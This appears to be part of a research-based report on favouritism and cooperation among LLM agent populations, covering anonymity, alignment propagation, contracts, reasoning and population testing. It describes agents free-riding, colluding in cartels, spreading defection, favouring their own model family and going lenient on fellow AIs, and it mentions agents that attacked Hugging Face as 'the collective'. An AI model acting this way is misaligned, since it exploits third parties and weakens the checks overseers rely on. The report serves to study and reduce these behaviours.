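Suppose that an agent has 3 units of confidence in its own answer and 1 in its peer's. If it adds 1 unit to its own answer and 4 to the peer's, it switches to the peer's answer with probability 5/9 (56 per cent). If it cannot tell who wrote which answer and adds 2.5 units to each, the probability falls to 3.5/9 (39 per cent).

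For Qwen2.5 32B on the medical questions, anonymity made agents 64.3 per cent less likely to abandon a right answer for a peer's wrong one, and 14.9 per cent less likely to abandon a wrong answer for a right one. Overall accuracy hardly changed in the three models compared. The researchers argue that this is to be expected, because removing names adds no evidence about the question. The two rates also cover only cases in which one agent is right and the other wrong, so they have little effect on overall accuracy when agents usually agree.

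A worrying side effect of anonymity is that agents may stop listening to experts. When the debaters had personas, anonymity reduced agents' conformity to a "doctor" from 52 to 35 per cent and to a general assistant from 64 to 43 per cent, a fall of about a third in both cases. But the doctor was no more accurate than the assistant, so the test cannot show what a team would lose if one member really knew more.

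This is indirect evidence about group favouritism, because the prompts identified an answer as the agent's own or a peer's and never mentioned groups. It supports the general idea that agents judge an answer more on its content when they don't know whose it is.

### Individual records without group tags

Agents can also judge each other on past conduct. Most of the models Chen tested gave more weight to a colleague's record than to its group. Complete anonymity prevents this, because an agent cannot learn which colleagues are reliable if their names change every time they meet.

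Stable pseudonyms could serve both aims. Each agent would keep one handle, such as A7, and other agents could look up what A7 had done. Neither the handle nor the record would mention a group, and only the orchestrator could connect A7 to a model or an owner.

Chen's agents had handles of this kind, but their logs also recorded everyone's group, so hiding the labels was not enough. Changing the handles is not enough either, because it separates each agent from its record. A developer adding pseudonyms to a running system should therefore delete the group tags from the logs and give every agent one permanent new handle. If the agents need their old reputations, the orchestrator can transfer their records to the new handles, though a distinctive record might identify its owner.

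Agents might also work out the groups for themselves. If A1, A4 and A7 always help one another and nobody else, anyone reading the log can guess they are a group. This is harder in a large population. On GPT-4.1 mini, the effect of shared history on favouritism fell from 5.95 points with groups of two to 3.49 with groups of nine. Chen attributes the drop to the difficulty of reconstructing larger groups from names, but the labels were visible in this comparison, so there may be another reason.

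Giving agents relevant information beyond the group label can also reduce favouritism. In the societies with unequal wealth, GPT-4.1 mini favoured its own group by 6.7 points when it could not see how much each agent had, and by 4.0 when it could. Knowing who was poor gave agents another basis for dividing the points.

Relying on records puts newcomers at a disadvantage. When Chen had agents divide points between an established member of their group and a newcomer, agents running on eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models gave the established member about 9 points and the newcomer about 1. A system that uses records would need to give new agents some work before they have earned anyone's trust.

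### Shaping the first rounds

Agents that have only seen even splits mostly keep splitting evenly, so a developer may be able to prevent favouritism by controlling how a population starts. One way is to begin with agents that treat everyone alike. (If a group has already gone wrong, a public reprimand from its members can help to repair the damage.)

In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether one trained agent could change the behaviour of a team, a process they call "alignment propagation". Two teams of five play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each team's members speak in turn and then decide by majority vote whether to cooperate. Each team gets 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Three rounds count for three, five and ten times as much.

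The researchers had a large model, Kimi-K2, write arguments for cooperating and used these arguments to train a smaller model, Qwen3 14B. They then put trained copies of Qwen3 14B in teams with untrained copies. In one test, the trained agents could state their vote but not argue for it.

| Trained agents in the team | Cooperation, agents speak freely | Cooperation, trained agents only state their vote |
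|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | – |
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 2 | 82% | 44% |
| 3 | 89% | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |

Part of the rise from 24.8 to 62.2 per cent comes from the trained agent's own vote rather than from persuasion. If five agents vote independently and the team cooperates 24.8 per cent of the time, each must vote to cooperate about 36 per cent of the time. Replacing one of them with an agent that always votes to cooperate would raise the team's rate to about 45 per cent, even if it persuaded none of the others. An agent that the researchers trained on general reasoning instead of cooperation raised the rate to 41 per cent.

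The last column of the table is also a poor measure of persuasion. Three or four trained agents are a majority on their own, so the team would have cooperated every time if they had all voted to cooperate. The restriction must have changed how the trained agents voted. The votes of untrained teammates are better evidence of persuasion. After hearing a single trained agent, they switched to cooperation 61 times and away from it 28 times.

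The opposing team probably did not cooperate in return. The 62 per cent counts only the choices of the team with the trained agent, and Hsing and colleagues state that the opponent in their main experiments was scripted to defect in every round. However, some silenced teams cooperated half the time and had a combined score of zero with their opponents, which is impossible against an opponent that always defects. This test may therefore have used a different opponent.

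Against an opponent that always defects, a team that cooperates in an ordinary round loses 6 points instead of 3, and the opponent gains 6 instead of losing 3. The team gives up 3 points to give outsiders 9 more, which makes sense only if it values outsiders' points at more than a third of its own, the same threshold as for helping in the twelve-agent example. The trained agent therefore persuaded its teammates to do the opposite of what parochial loyalty predicts. But it also made them easy to exploit, and a developer would rarely want an agent to treat its users' interests this way.

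The effect depended on the setting. With one trained agent in a team of five, cooperation rose from 38 to 80 per cent in a game about sharing computer chips, but only from 32 to 36 per cent in one about trade tariffs. Cooperation also spread little to untrained agents in a simulated world where 100 agents met in pairs to trade sugar and spice. Untrained agents completed 34.8 per cent of their deals with one another when there were no trained agents, and 38.2 per cent when half the population was trained.

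Bad behaviour can spread in the same way. A single agent trained to argue for defection reduced cooperation in a team of Llama models from 62 to 13 per cent. Some of the good influence remained when the researchers replaced three trained agents with untrained ones, though the new agents could still see the results of earlier rounds. Cooperation fell from 100 to 82.5 per cent.

### Contracts and mediators

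The effects of persuasion and good examples may not last if agents earn more by defecting. The alternative is to change the incentives so that even a selfish agent does best by cooperating. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this on six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents played four games, among them the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, with instructions to earn as many points as possible for themselves.

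In one prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Suppose the players sign a contract under which anyone who defects gives the other 2 points. Each player now earns 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whether the other cooperates or defects. Both players should therefore cooperate, whatever they think of each other.

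A mediator achieves something similar without payments. Players can let it choose their moves, knowing that it will cooperate if both delegate to it and defect if only one does, so neither gains by staying out to exploit the other. In the experiment, the agents proposed their own contracts and mediators and voted on which to use.

The table shows how much of the possible gain the agents achieved, from 0 per cent if everyone defects to 100 per cent if everyone cooperates. In the last column, higher-scoring models became more common and lower-scoring ones rarer.

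| | Six models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 7% | 2% |
| New partners, with records of their games and their past partners' games | 23% | – |
| New partners, with records of their own games only | 32% | – |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Records did little to produce cooperation. Agents cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record yet, and longer records reduced cooperation further. These results do not necessarily contradict Chen's, which concern how agents divide points between two others. A record can stop an agent from giving more points to an unhelpful member of its own group and still not be enough to make the agent cooperate.

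This experiment does not measure favouritism directly, because its agents had no group labels. A good contract should still reduce favouritism, because even an agent that cares nothing for outsiders would benefit from cooperating with them. In the twelve-agent example, a loyal agent gave up 1 point to give a teammate 3, which made an outsider lose 5. If the agent also had to make up the outsider's loss, it would give up 6 points for a teammate's 3. An agent would do this only if it valued its teammate's points more than twice as much as its own.

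A contract can reduce favouritism against an outsider only if the outsider is a party to it. Agents could also use contracts to hold a cartel together, by making each seller pay a penalty for lowering its price. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation can turn into collusion when agents disregard everyone outside their agreement. Agents may also vote for proposals from their own family, as they did when voting for leaders. The weaker models GPT-4o and Qwen3 30B often failed to let the mediator act for them when this was their best choice.

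### Asking agents to reason

Asking models to reason before answering made them less likely to follow a wrong majority, and it narrowed the gap between insiders and outsiders in *LLMs Trust Their Own*. However, reasoning also helps an agent pursue its goal, and exploiting others may be the best way to do that.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason contributed less in a public goods game. Llama 3.3 70B put in an average of 18.7 of its 20 tokens, while o1-mini put in 5.4. In each round, agents could choose whether to join a group whose members could punish or reward one another. Llama joined up to 99 per cent of the time and o1-mini 28 per cent. One o1-mini agent wrote that, because the others usually contributed about 10 tokens, its best strategy was "to free-ride".

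These are different models from different companies, so reasoning may not be the only cause. Tewolde and colleagues made a closer comparison by testing Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Both versions defected consistently when there was no contract or other mechanism, and so did Qwen3 30B, a non-reasoning model. The researchers suggest that newer models may have learned this behaviour from training on other models' reasoning. If so, turning reasoning off would not restore cooperation.

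Free-riding can also make a remedy look better than it is. An agent that helps nobody treats insiders and outsiders equally, so its favouritism score is zero. A developer who made the agents reason and then measured only the difference in how they treated the two groups could mistake free-riding for fairness.

Reasoning helps agents check answers, and it can also support cooperation when a contract makes cooperating the best choice. In *CoopEval*, agents usually gave self-interest as the reason for their decisions, including decisions to cooperate.

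### A wider shared identity

The social psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio proposed that people become fairer to outsiders when they come to see both groups as parts of a larger one. Under their common in-group identity model, people extend their favouritism to former outsiders and need not stop favouring insiders.

*Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (2026) applies the model to attitudes towards Latin American immigrants in the United States. In one version, a chatbot presents immigrants' integration as strengthening a shared national "we". In another, based on dual identity, it acknowledges their separate heritage but presents them as part of a wider American identity.

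Agents may take on a new identity easily. After Chen moved agents to another group, most soon favoured strangers with the new group's label. But a wider identity may not help much if the old labels stay visible. The agents in Del Giudice and colleagues' games already belonged to one team with one goal, and they still split by family. Replacing the family labels with a single team label should work better, though the benefit might come entirely from hiding the families.

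Which wider group agents are asked to identify with matters more than how easily they adopt it. If a developer tells agents from several companies that they are all fellow AI agents, humans become the outsiders. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* reports that agents stopped favouring their own group when they learned that the outsiders were human, but that the bias can persist when agents are unsure. An agent that knows someone only by an account name will often be unsure whether that person is human.

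Wider loyalty could also weaken the checks that agents make on one another. A reviewer that sees every AI agent as a colleague may be more lenient towards all of them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face already called themselves "the collective". It would be safer to define the group by the work and include the people it serves or affects. That still leaves some people outside, so agents also need a rule against harming others that applies regardless of group membership.

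### What to record when testing a population

Each of these remedies can change how agents treat one another without changing how a single agent behaves alone, so developers need to test whole populations. The log should record which agent took each action, which agent it was directed at and which others the agent could have chosen. Otherwise a test may miss agents that are polite to everyone they contact but rarely contact outsiders. The method Del Giudice and colleagues used to find factions requires only each agent's decision in every round and the recipients of its messages, which many systems could log.

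The orchestrator should log each agent's real model, team and owner, as well as the label that other agents saw. An auditor can then check for bias based on any of these attributes, including ones the developer had not considered. The log should also show what information each agent had about the others at the time, because giving more work to a member of its own group with a better record may be sensible. It should include humans and agents outside the system too, because a remedy that makes two teams fairer to each other may also help them exploit a third party.

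The test should report the total help agents gave, the difference between groups, and any errors, refusals and missed deadlines. Repeating it with labels hidden, shown and shuffled would reveal whether the labels cause the difference.

A test for favouritism should also start from more than one history. GPT-6 Astra split points evenly when it played only with copies of itself, but favoured insiders after seeing a partisan record. A population that passes when it starts with a fair history should therefore be tested again after a few partisan agents have joined.
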